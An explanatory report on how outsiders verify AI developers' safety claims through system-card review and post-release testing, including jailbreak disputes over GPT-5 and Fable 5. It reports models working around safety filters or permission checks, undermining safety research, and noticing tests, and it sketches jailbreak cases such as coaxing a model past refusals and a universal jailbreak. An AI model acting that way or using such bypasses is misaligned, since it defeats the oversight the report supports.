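# Independent testing of AI models after release as a check on developers' safety claims

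## Safety claims and the ways outsiders can check them

When a company releases an AI model, it usually publishes a report, called a system card (or a "model card" by some developers), that describes its tests of the model and its safeguards against misuse. The report contains safety claims, which are statements about what the model cannot do, what it will not do, or what the developer prevents it from doing. Outsiders, meaning people who do not work for the developer, can check these claims in three ways. In document review, they judge the claims from the developer's reports without using the model. In pre-deployment testing, they test the model before its public release, with access granted by the developer. In post-release testing, the subject of this report, they test the model after it is public, usually with the same access as any customer.

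Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. The summary of the model's *System Card* (2026) includes the sentence "We have not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1." A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to give help that its safeguards should block. Anthropic grades jailbreaks by how much an attacker gains over existing tools, how many different tasks the technique works on, how much human effort an actual attack still takes, and how easily someone could obtain the technique. A critical jailbreak would be severe on all four criteria.

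Read literally, the sentence describes Anthropic's own search, so only Anthropic's records could contradict it. Most readers, though, want to know whether such a jailbreak exists. An outsider could study the card to judge how hard the company and its contractors looked, or open an account and look for one. Finding one would nearly settle the question, although the finder and Anthropic would still have to agree on how to grade it, and the grading scale is Anthropic's own draft. A month of searching without success would be much weaker evidence, because someone more skilled might still find one, and Anthropic does not expect its filters to be perfectly robust. Outsiders can start testing only on the day that everyone else can, including attackers.

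### Four kinds of safety claim

A capability claim holds that a model cannot do something. For example, Anthropic determined, "with some uncertainty", that Claude Mythos 5.1 (the same model as Fable 5.1, with looser safeguards for vetted users) does not cross its CB-2 threshold. A model over that threshold could replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, contains a blunter example: "this model cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons development".

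If testers get a model to do something its developer said it could not do, they refute the claim. Failed attempts support the claim only to the extent that the testers tried hard and the model was free to help, and a public model often is not. Anthropic took several of its own biology scores from an earlier version without safeguards, because refusals would have made the model look weaker than it is, but customers have no access to such a version. When the filters around Fable 5.1 flag a cybersecurity request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead on most interfaces, so a test of Fable's hacking skill through an ordinary account would mostly measure Opus 4.8.

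A safeguard claim is a claim that the developer blocks a model from helping with something, whether or not the model is capable of it. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1 blocks searches for security flaws in compiled programs, a technique more common among attackers, but allows them in source code, where they mostly help defenders. The sentence about critical jailbreaks is also a safeguard claim. Customer access is well suited to testing these claims because they are about how the model behaves for customers. The most damaging finding would be a universal jailbreak, a single reusable method that gets past the safeguards for most harmful requests in a domain.

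A behavior claim concerns what a model tends to do, for example that it rarely deceives its users or cheats on its tasks. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and caught the model working around safety filters or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses. One bad act by the public model would not refute that figure, because the claim is about a rate. To show with 95% confidence that a behavior occurs less than once in 10,000 responses, a tester would need about 30,000 responses without a single case, using the rule of thumb of three divided by the rate. The test tasks would also have to resemble those that Anthropic's staff gave the model, which outsiders cannot see.

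Models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, which further complicates this. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, returned to this issue six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), adding a note that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. This applies to outsiders' tests as much as to the company's own.

A comparison claim ranks one model against another. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the same release called GPT-6 Astra "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. An outsider can run the same test on both models, so there is less need to agree on how hard the test should be. The choice of test still matters a great deal. For one measure, OpenAI used prompts that its automated attackers had written to defeat earlier GPT models, and said it therefore expected those models to do worse.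 The older model may also have changed, because OpenAI notes that its comparison figures may come from later versions of a model than the one it first launched.

Many sentences in system cards mix claims about a model's abilities with claims about its safeguards. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 gives users no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 does. This holds only because filters pass risky requests to Opus 4.8, though it reads like a comparison of the two models' abilities. A tester who got past the filters could disprove the claim even though neither model's abilities had changed.

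### What a tester of a public model meets

Developers' model-level safeguards are behaviors the model learns in training, especially refusal. Their system-level safeguards surround the model and include monitors, simple filters, and classifiers, which Anthropic describes as AI systems that accompany a model and detect and block dangerous uses. For Fable 5.1, a detector checks the model's internal activity on all traffic and flags whatever looks related to cybersecurity. A second language model then examines the flagged traffic and uses the detector's verdict to help decide whether to block the conversation.

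The meaning of a test result depends on which layer of safeguards the test covers. OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests in the GPT-6 Astra card on the main model alone, without the classifiers that guard it in production. A customer uses both together and may not be able to tell which of them refused a request. The company and an outside tester can therefore report quite different numbers and both be right. An open-weight model is one whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download, run and modify. The download includes the model-level safeguards, which anyone with the weights can try to remove by further training, but not the system-level safeguards, which stay on the developer's servers.

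Testers of a closed model normally have black-box access, meaning that they see its inputs and outputs but not its internals. They work through the app or through the API, the interface by which programs send requests to a model on the developer's servers. They cannot switch off the filters or see the internal activity that Anthropic's detector monitors. They also cannot easily tell whether the system has changed since they tested it last week. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent inspection of AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an assessment's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting the model and the software around it.

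The remaining difficulty is elicitation, which means getting a model to do the most it can. A model that fails a task when first given a simple request may succeed with better instructions, more attempts or the right tools. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, lists the usual methods: rewording the prompt, changing the settings that control how the model picks words, training it further on the subject, getting around its safeguards, and building software around it. That software is called the harness, and it consists of the prompts, tools, memory, retries and limits of a test. Two teams with different harnesses can get different scores from the same model.

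Before it took its present name in February 2025, the institute acknowledged that it had "a long way to go" before it could say that its tests came near what a determined user might achieve. Testers can also overstate a model's capability by tuning their harness on the same tasks they later score, so the institute uses separate tasks for tuning and scoring. With that precaution, a capability test gives a lower bound on what the model can do. Testers have to judge how much more it can do, and outsiders who must work through the filters have less evidence for that judgment.

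### From training to release

Five stages make up the life of a model, though plenty of models never reach the last.

| Stage | Who uses the model | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer's researchers | Pre-deployment testing of early versions, by invitation |
| Use inside the company | The developer's staff | Pre-deployment testing, by invitation |
| Limited release | Partners and vetted customers | Pre-deployment testing, by invitation |
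| Public release by app or API | Anyone with an account | Document review; post-release testing with black-box access |
| Release of weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Document review; post-release testing with access to the internals |

A model's use inside the company that developed it can itself pose serious risks. Before OpenAI's staff could use GPT-6 Astra widely as a coding agent, the model had to pass alignment tests (checks that it acts as its developer intends) and go through a period of restricted use. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, again has a separate section on internal deployment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers all the company's models, goes further. For several kinds of misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, Anthropic judged catastrophic harm less likely from outside use than from use inside the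 company. If that is right, post-release testing misses some of the most serious risk because it does not cover internal use.

Limited release has become common for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 as a preview for partners, and it planned to open the most advanced cybersecurity functions of GPT-6 Astra to a group of testers first. The limited stage can be short. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic at first limited its Mythos model to a handful of organizations because it thought no existing safeguards were sufficient. Less than three months later, it released a public version with new safeguards.

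One model can also be at two stages of release at once. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, with Fable 5.2 open to anyone under strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and Mythos 5.2 available to organizations by application. An outsider who tests Fable 5.2 is testing only the public configuration.

Document review can begin within hours of publication and requires little beyond a knowledgeable reader's time. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, regularly works through system cards section by section. Two days after the release of Mythos 5.2, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, but complained that the company had left unclear what score would have crossed it. A reader can find such a gap without using the model.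 Other faults appear only when someone runs the tests, as the Frontier Model Forum concedes about reviews of method. The Forum says outsiders can either repeat the developer's own tests to see whether the results hold or test the same claim with methods they choose themselves.

Testers face a deadline before a model's release but not after it. The AI Security Institute estimates that its quickest, automated round of testing takes one to two weeks from start to report, and that its most thorough work, with expert attackers and sometimes trials on human volunteers, takes several weeks. The institute recommends testing again when a developer adds tools to a model or lets customers train it further, or when someone discovers a new way to draw out its abilities, since any of these can make an old result obsolete. A test six months after launch may therefore find something that no one could have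 found before launch.

### Who tests, and what they want from the result

Government institutes test models so they can tell ministers and security agencies what the models can do. The AI Security Institute also uses public models as a baseline for comparison with new ones. It has no product to sell, and it lists freedom from conflicts of interest as an advantage of outside testing. But it also wants to be a "constructive partner" to developers and depends on their cooperation for early access, which gives it some reason to avoid embarrassing them.

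Nonprofits such as METR, whose researchers also tested Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic, depend on donors and on a reputation for careful work. Many were founded by people who consider advanced AI dangerous, so an alarming result tends to support their case. Academics need publications, and a broken safeguard generally makes a better paper than an intact one. Some also work with the companies whose models they test. ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can turn known software flaws into working attacks, had a team mostly from universities that also included people from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

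Breaking a famous model is good advertising for a security company, but the company may have a reason to hold back if the developer is also its customer. Gray Swan, which builds automated tools for attacking AI systems, ran some of the tests in the GPT-6 Astra card with OpenAI, and Trajectory Labs attacked Fable 5.1 under contract to Anthropic. Hobbyists mostly want the respect of their peers, and sometimes a bounty. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, one hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, shortly after its launch, and Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak. Whether it counted as a jailbreak mattered to both their reputations.

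Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work for organizations that test models, want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to observe a waiting period when they move to or from a developer. Post-release testing has a cruder protection against bias, because someone with the opposite interest can usually repeat the test on the same model. This works best with open weights, because the model stays the same.

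Brundage and colleagues observe that most outside assessment today relies on public information and public products, and they call both "valuable but insufficient". Whether they are right about the products depends on which safety claim is being tested and whether the results come in time to act on. A developer can tighten a filter on its own servers after a tester finds a hole in it. But it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, or undo harm that a model did inside the company before outsiders could test it.

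## What reading a safety report can and cannot establish

For some claims, document review is the only check open to outsiders. A reviewer finds the claim in the system card and the test that the developer offers as evidence. The reviewer then looks for the threshold, meaning the result that would have led the developer to a different conclusion, and compares it with the model's result to see whether the claim follows. A fault at any of these steps weakens the developer's argument but does not show that the claim is false.

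### One claim, read and then tested

OpenAI released its reasoning model o3 in April 2025 and wrote in the system card that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. This implies a capability claim, that o3 could not yet do so. OpenAI's safety framework, its standing policy for judging and handling dangerous models, reserves the label "High" for models that can give such help. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the definition, which requires the help to go beyond what a novice could get from the tools available in 2021.

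OpenAI's evidence on o3 comes from four tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of developers' safety practices, reviewed them in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. On one test, o3 did so well that OpenAI thought the test was nearing saturation, the point at which it becomes too easy to tell strong models apart. On the other three, o3 matched or beat human experts. OpenAI did not explain what score would have indicated a dangerous capability, or why these scores did not. Stein-Perlman concluded that the results did not rule out that capability and seemed, if anything, to suggest it.

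One of the four was the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model has to find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI reported 59% for both o3 and its older model o1. Most readers would conclude that o3 was no better at virology than o1. OpenAI disclosed that it used a multiple-choice version with one correct answer per question. An expert might have suspected that this version was too easy to show a difference, but could not have confirmed it from the card.

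SecureBio, the biosecurity organization that designed the test, later gave both models a harder version in which they had to pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared the two pairs of scores in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* and suggested that the easier version may have been saturated. SecureBio's advice came out after the card, so OpenAI had not ignored it. The card also used a slightly different set of questions, so the gap between the models matters more here than the scores.

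The tester found an improvement that a reader of the safety report could not see. But the test did not settle whether o3 had crossed the High threshold, and a better test could not have settled it either, because OpenAI had never said what score would count as crossing it.

### Reading with a checklist

The most developed checklist for this kind of reading is STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues set out in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its 28 criteria apply to how a developer reports benchmark tests (fixed sets of scored questions) in chemistry and biology. They cover the threat a test is relevant to, how its makers built and graded it, how testers tried to draw out the model's full abilities, the scores, the baseline for comparison, and the interpretation. For example, a reviewer checks whether the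 developer reported which safeguards were active during the test and how long it had to interpret the results before release.

STREAM grades the reporting of tests rather than their quality, so a developer that described a poor test in full would score well. The standard also does not cover tests in which experts attack the model freely, or trials that measure how much a model helps people.

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the reports for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of spring 2025. For most of the tests, two of the three authors scored the report independently. All three then settled the disagreements and gave each company a chance to object. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the criterion in part or in full. No report met the other seven, which included giving a sample question, describing elicitation in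 full, and stating what result would have disproved the conclusion. The documentation of individual tests scored much lower than this combined result. The best-documented tests in the Gemini report met 5 of 19 applicable criteria, at least in part.

Reading the report also let Reed and colleagues reinterpret Gemini 2.5 Pro's results without running the model. Google DeepMind had compared its scores only with those of earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from published papers and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The virology comparison makes the model look better than it should, because the experts had taken the harder version of the test.

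### Faults that reading can reveal

The most common fault AI Lab Watch found in its review of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic was missing thresholds. Google DeepMind ruled out dangerous biological capabilities in Gemini 2.5 Pro without saying what results would have led it to conclude otherwise. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 had no dangerous hacking capabilities, based partly on tests on three simulated networks. But for these tests it reported only that Opus 4 generally did better than an earlier model, which had already passed two of the three.

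Weak elicitation is harder to judge from a document. A reader can sometimes see how many attempts a model had, which can change the score a great deal. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its test of AI research skill, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Usually, though, someone has to run the test again to find out how much the developer missed. Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 on one set of AI research tasks. METR had got 0.51 from the same model, though Anthropic cautions that the two scores are not directly comparable. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, one result rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman still judged that Meta's model had no dangerous hacking abilities, and that the company had reached a correct conclusion by bad reasoning.

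Stein-Perlman admits to cherry-picking these examples because developers publish too little for a systematic analysis. The examples show that elicitation can fail badly, but not how often. The companies' arguments have changed since then. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a follow-up to the review, describes how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI began to say that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities, and to rely on safeguards to prevent misuse. Customers are better placed to test claims about safeguards.

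A reader can find other faults only by comparing documents. In its report on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic said one biology benchmark was saturated and could no longer be used to rule out danger. According to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic later reported that Claude 4 scored below the threshold on the same benchmark, without repeating the earlier warning.

Safety frameworks change too, often without a clear announcement. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced commitments through successive versions of seven developers' frameworks. It counted 392 material changes in revisions for which the developer had published some account. For 64% of these changes, the account did not tell readers what had changed and in which direction. For 30%, it did not even name the kind of commitment affected. For instance, Google DeepMind removed the example "2x" from a threshold about the acceleration of AI research, while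 its announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened". Across all the revisions, about three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document.

Zhu did most of the coding with Claude models, and no second person checked it independently. The models often disagreed with Zhu about whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part, so the 64% is less certain than the 30%. Either way, someone who reads only the current framework will miss much of what the developer used to promise.

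### Scoring whole companies

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practices found across the twelve would have scored 54%, which makes it harder to argue that the standard was unrealistic up to that level. Every company scored below 25% on saying how much risk it would accept, and phrases such as "may consider" left many decisions open.

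These scores measure whether a company has made written commitments. The authors note that they did not judge the quality of the commitments, and that a framework may not reflect what a company does. A company with a high score has promised more, and in more detail, so outsiders can at least hold it to those promises.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) is broader. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3 and sent them a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, deciding for themselves how to weigh the evidence. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

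The panel found that no company had run a human uplift trial on its flagship model under review. Such a trial compares people with and without the model's help to measure how much more harm they could do with it. Almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. One panelist criticized "gaping holes" in xAI's testing, including the lack of any data on AI research skill. A careful reader can find gaps like these, assuming the company would have mentioned the work if it had done it.

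That condition makes the low grades hard to interpret. The institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice. DeepSeek's F for risk assessment mainly reflects how little it published, so outsiders can learn little from it about how DeepSeek's models would behave. The Index also includes indicators for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement in favor of prohibiting superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. These indicators are relevant to a company's attitude but are not evidence about its models.

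A document's score depends heavily on how much weight each topic gets. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) assigns 25% of its score to safety evaluation and 4% to risk mitigations, so a developer that reported no mitigations would lose only four points out of 100. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), another proposal for standard reporting, warns that developers may present a high completeness score as proof of good testing, when it measures only how well they documented the testing.

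A review of a single system card can be more informative than a score. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, published in 2026 by the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The reviewers found safety regressions despite the card's reassuring headline. In tests by the AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research, meaning that it worked against attempts to test its behavior. The card included this result, but the reviewers objected that Anthropic had given it too little prominence. They found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5 and considered the problem common across the industry.

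### What a reader has to take on trust

All these reviews start from the numbers that developers choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify companies' claims and "must assume" that their official reports are truthful, but these reports can contain errors. One day after publishing the system card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic removed a quotation attributed to the new model because an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced it. Anthropic also corrected its account of findings by an outside group, Eleos AI Research, to match the latest version of the group's report. Eleos could have noticed that its findings were misdescribed, but an ordinary reader had no way to tell that the quotation came from a different model.

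Simula's reviewers found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card. Some depended on Anthropic's internal harnesses, on very large computing budgets, or on settings that the public API does not offer. Anthropic may well have reported these results accurately, but readers have to rely on its own account.

Failures that nobody looked for are even harder to detect by reading a report. A reader can notice that xAI published nothing about AI research skill, because the whole subject is missing. But if a company tests its safeguards with a thousand harmful requests and the weakness lies in some other kind of request, the card will look complete. Outside testers, like attackers, can try requests that aren't in the developer's test set.

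The model that the developer tested may also differ from the one that customers use. STREAM asks developers to name the exact version they tested, but a reader cannot confirm that the API serves that version. The difference is greater for agents, which add planning, tools and memory to a model. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, developers had disclosed safety tests of the agent itself for only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy. For the others, a reader has at best a card for the underlying model.

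Developers also disclose less than they used to. The average score on Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much they disclose, fell from 58 to 40 between its last two releases, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026).

### What only the documents can show

Readers of a safety report can learn some things that customers cannot learn by using the model. The leading companies run many capability tests on versions that customers cannot use, including "helpful-only" versions trained not to refuse. A well-documented test of a helpful-only version can therefore be stronger evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability than an outsider's failed attempts on the public version.

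Documents can also explain test results. Simula's reviewers identified, from the card alone, a background security measure that lowers the model's performance on advanced tasks without explicit notice to users. Someone who tested the model without reading the card could have mistaken this effect for a limit of the model's ability. Nobody outside could have tested the model when Simula published its analysis, because a US export control directive had led Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every user.

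Outside testers cannot learn from the public product how a company used a model internally or what decisions it made internally. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in a survey that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". None of the other companies disclosed how its external tests related to internal use. The institute's panel also learned from OpenAI's framework that the company's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group.

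### What developers must publish in California and New York

Until recently, all of these documents were voluntary. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework (statute quoted by METR). They must also publish transparency reports. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, these reports cover the model's capabilities and intended uses, the results of risk assessments, any third-party evaluations, and the measures to reduce risk. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

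New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the frameworks and transparency reports required by the amended act as identical to California's. A large developer's report must include its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much third-party evaluators took part.

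Neither law requires an outsider to check that a report is accurate. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. Readers may still learn little about any evaluators it did use. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omit the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and the access they had. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

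Both states can penalize developers. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what counts as a violation. A violation may also be hard to prove because the frameworks contain so much discretionary language. New York is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the office's authority to make rules and enforce the law as broad. The office could perhaps use this authority to examine reports more closely, but the statute does not require it to verify each one.

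The laws put some information about internal use in writing. Under SB 53, a developer must explain in its framework how it governs internal use of its models, and must submit regular summaries of its own assessments of catastrophic risk. The laws have done less to help readers see how policies change. Zhu found that the share of changes readers could not fully identify was 60% in three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% in five revisions after it. Eight revisions are too few to judge the law's effect. But SB 53 requires a developer to justify a revision, not to list what it changed, so readers still have to compare the old and new texts.

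## What a jailbreak found after launch shows

Once a model is public, anyone can test a claim about its safeguards by trying to get past them, and someone often reports success within days. How much a jailbreak proves depends on what the developer claimed. A single jailbreak refutes the claim that nobody can bypass the safeguards, but it is compatible with the claim that jailbreaks are rare, narrow or hard to find. To show that jailbreaks are not rare, a tester would have to count the failed attempts as well as the successful ones. The claim that they are narrow is false only if one method works on many different tasks, and the claim that they are hard to find is false only if the method took little skill, time or money to find.

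### What the developers claimed

In the system card it published with Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, Anthropic wrote that breaking the model's cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". It expected its classifiers to survive several days of continuous attack by top experts. Three days later, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the company wrote that every safeguard in the industry is open to jailbreaks of limited scope and that someone will probably find universal ones. It aimed to keep the limited ones narrow and make the universal ones very expensive to produce. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks similarly called such safeguards "speed bumps rather than barricades" in comments to SC Media.

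The card also listed attacks that had worked before launch. In a public contest, people made about 100,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 with safeguards much like Fable 5's, and two succeeded, each on a single fairly simple task. The AI Security Institute tested Fable 5's final safeguards and within a few hours got answers to individual questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a long one. An outsider who found another narrow jailbreak after launch would therefore have confirmed what Anthropic had already published.

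Anthropic's prediction about several days of expert attack was riskier, because a team that found a universal jailbreak in an afternoon would have contradicted it. But Anthropic did not define what it meant for the classifiers to hold up. The institute had already disproved the prediction before the model came out if answers to individual questions count as a failure, but not if only complete attacks count.

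OpenAI's safety claims for GPT-5, released on August 7, 2025, mostly compared it with earlier models. According to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method* (2025), OpenAI said that a new training method had made GPT-5 safer than o3 when users sent malicious prompts. OpenAI also reported that GPT-5 did about as well as o3 and the older GPT-4o on StrongReject, an academic jailbreak benchmark. A jailbreak of GPT-5 cannot refute either comparison unless someone tries the same attack on the other models.

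### GPT-5's first day

Before GPT-5's release, OpenAI's staff and outside testers spent about 5,000 hours red-teaming it (attacking it to find weaknesses). Within a day of the release, at least three groups (NeuralTrust, Tenable and SPLX) said they had jailbroken it and obtained instructions for making explosive or incendiary devices. In the reply SC Media printed, an OpenAI spokesperson did not dispute the findings and said the company was continually improving its safeguards.

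The contrast between 5,000 hours and one day is weaker evidence against OpenAI than it seems, because the two numbers measure different things. The first is the work that OpenAI's testers put in, and the second is calendar time. NeuralTrust already had its technique when GPT-5 came out, and Tenable's resembled one that others had developed earlier. Nobody knows how many people tried that day and failed. OpenAI's testers may also have found similar weaknesses that the company decided it could tolerate.

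NeuralTrust and Tenable both got GPT-5 to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, a simple firebomb that people can read about without AI. SecurityWeek's *Red Teams Jailbreak GPT-5 With Ease, Warn It’s ‘Nearly Unusable’ for Enterprise* calls this request a common way to prove a jailbreak. The results show that skilled people could overcome GPT-5's refusals in as few as three or four messages. They also justify criticism of the testing before launch, because a developer can try existing techniques itself. They provide little evidence about whether GPT-5 would have helped with something much more dangerous, such as a biological weapon.

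All three groups sell security products or services. SPLX used the strongest language, calling GPT-5 without added instructions "nearly unusable for enterprise out of the box". It ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios and scored the model at 2.4% for security and 13.6% for safety. When SPLX added a basic set of safety instructions, the scores rose to 43.4% and 57.1%. Because SPLX sells protection, it benefits from finding that a bare model is unsafe and that added protection helps a great deal, although that does not make the finding wrong.

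SPLX also ran its tests on GPT-4o and found the older model more robust. Of the three groups' findings that day, this one comes closest to testing OpenAI's claim. It seems to conflict with OpenAI's result on StrongReject, but the two companies used different attacks, so both results could be accurate.

### The dispute over Fable 5

Within days of Fable 5's release, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have jailbroken it. SecurityWeek reported that Pliny posted screenshots of what appeared to be useful information about hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny also published what they said was Fable 5's system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer gives a model. The system prompt matters little here, because Anthropic publishes its system prompts and does not treat their disclosure as a security failure.

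Anthropic disputed the claim, saying that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs and that the others contained only general information available in public sources. It said Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, a longstanding weakness of nearly all language models, but had not got past the separate classifiers that guard against the most dangerous uses. It also said it had reviewed recent usage more widely and found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to obtain dangerous content.

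Outsiders who know the subject can check some of this reply by comparing the screenshots with public sources. It is harder for them to tell which model wrote an answer. Opus 4.8 usually answers the requests that the classifiers flag, so an answer in a Fable 5 conversation may come from the older model. That may explain the outputs that Anthropic disowned, although SecurityWeek's article does not name the model that produced them. Only Anthropic could settle the question, by checking its logs. Outsiders also cannot verify what the company says about its review of recent usage.

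The disagreement was partly about what "jailbreak" means. In its reply, Anthropic reserved the word for techniques that bypass its core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Later that month, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) defined jailbreaks more broadly, as techniques that bypass a model's safeguards, and described those reported so far for Fable 5 as minor. Since refusals are safeguards too, anyone who overcame Fable 5's refusals had found at least a minor jailbreak under the broader definition. A jailbreak in this sense need not produce dangerous output, and SecurityWeek's account does not show that any of the outputs was dangerous.

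### How far a jailbreak reaches

When someone overcomes a model's refusal, the safeguards trained into the model have failed, but the classifiers around it may still stop a more dangerous request. Getting past a classifier is more serious, but the content may still be harmless, because Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably benign. It calls this buffer the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM, complained that the model rejected even innocuous tasks such as reading a blog post, according to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*. Someone who gets the model to do a task like that has bypassed a safeguard without gaining anything an attacker needs.

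A narrow harmful jailbreak gets a model to do something specific that the developer meant to prevent. Before launch, the contractor Trajectory Labs found a way to make Opus 4.8, running with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's, exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. The testers also got past the safeguards on several simpler tasks, but those methods did not work on other tasks.

A universal jailbreak spares the attacker from starting again for each task. The AI Security Institute found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026, according to the think tank CNAS (2026). No tester had found one for Fable 5 by the end of June, and its safeguards also held in tests that the nonprofit FAR.AI described a month later in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The institute's own attack on Fable 5 is hard to classify because it worked on questions across several areas of hacking,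 which is more than a narrow jailbreak does, but did not reliably produce a complete attack.

A jailbreak can be broad without giving an attacker much help. A universal jailbreak of a weak model may only unlock things the attacker could already do. But a narrow jailbreak of a very capable model could give some attackers all they need by revealing one unknown flaw in software that millions of people use.

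### Anthropic's severity scale

In July 2026, Anthropic published Cyber Jailbreak Severity, a draft scale for grading jailbreaks that it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It argued that without a shared scale, developers cannot agree on which findings are urgent, nor governments on when to act. The table shows how graders score the scale's four criteria.

| Criterion | What raises the score | What lowers it |
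|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up, with severe consequences if misused | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same, or an expert has to sort good outputs from bad |
| Breadth of capability gain | The same method works on many targets, tasks or types of attack | The method works on only one software flaw |
| Ease of weaponization | The method works on the first or second try, for people with little skill at using language models | The method takes skilled prompting and many retries |
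| Discoverability | The method is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

Graders add up the four scores to get a provisional level: 0 (none, or "informational"), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) or 4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets level 0, however broad or easy it is. Otherwise, graders can raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it because a single output is dangerous enough on its own, because the developer has no quick fix, or because the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another known weakness.

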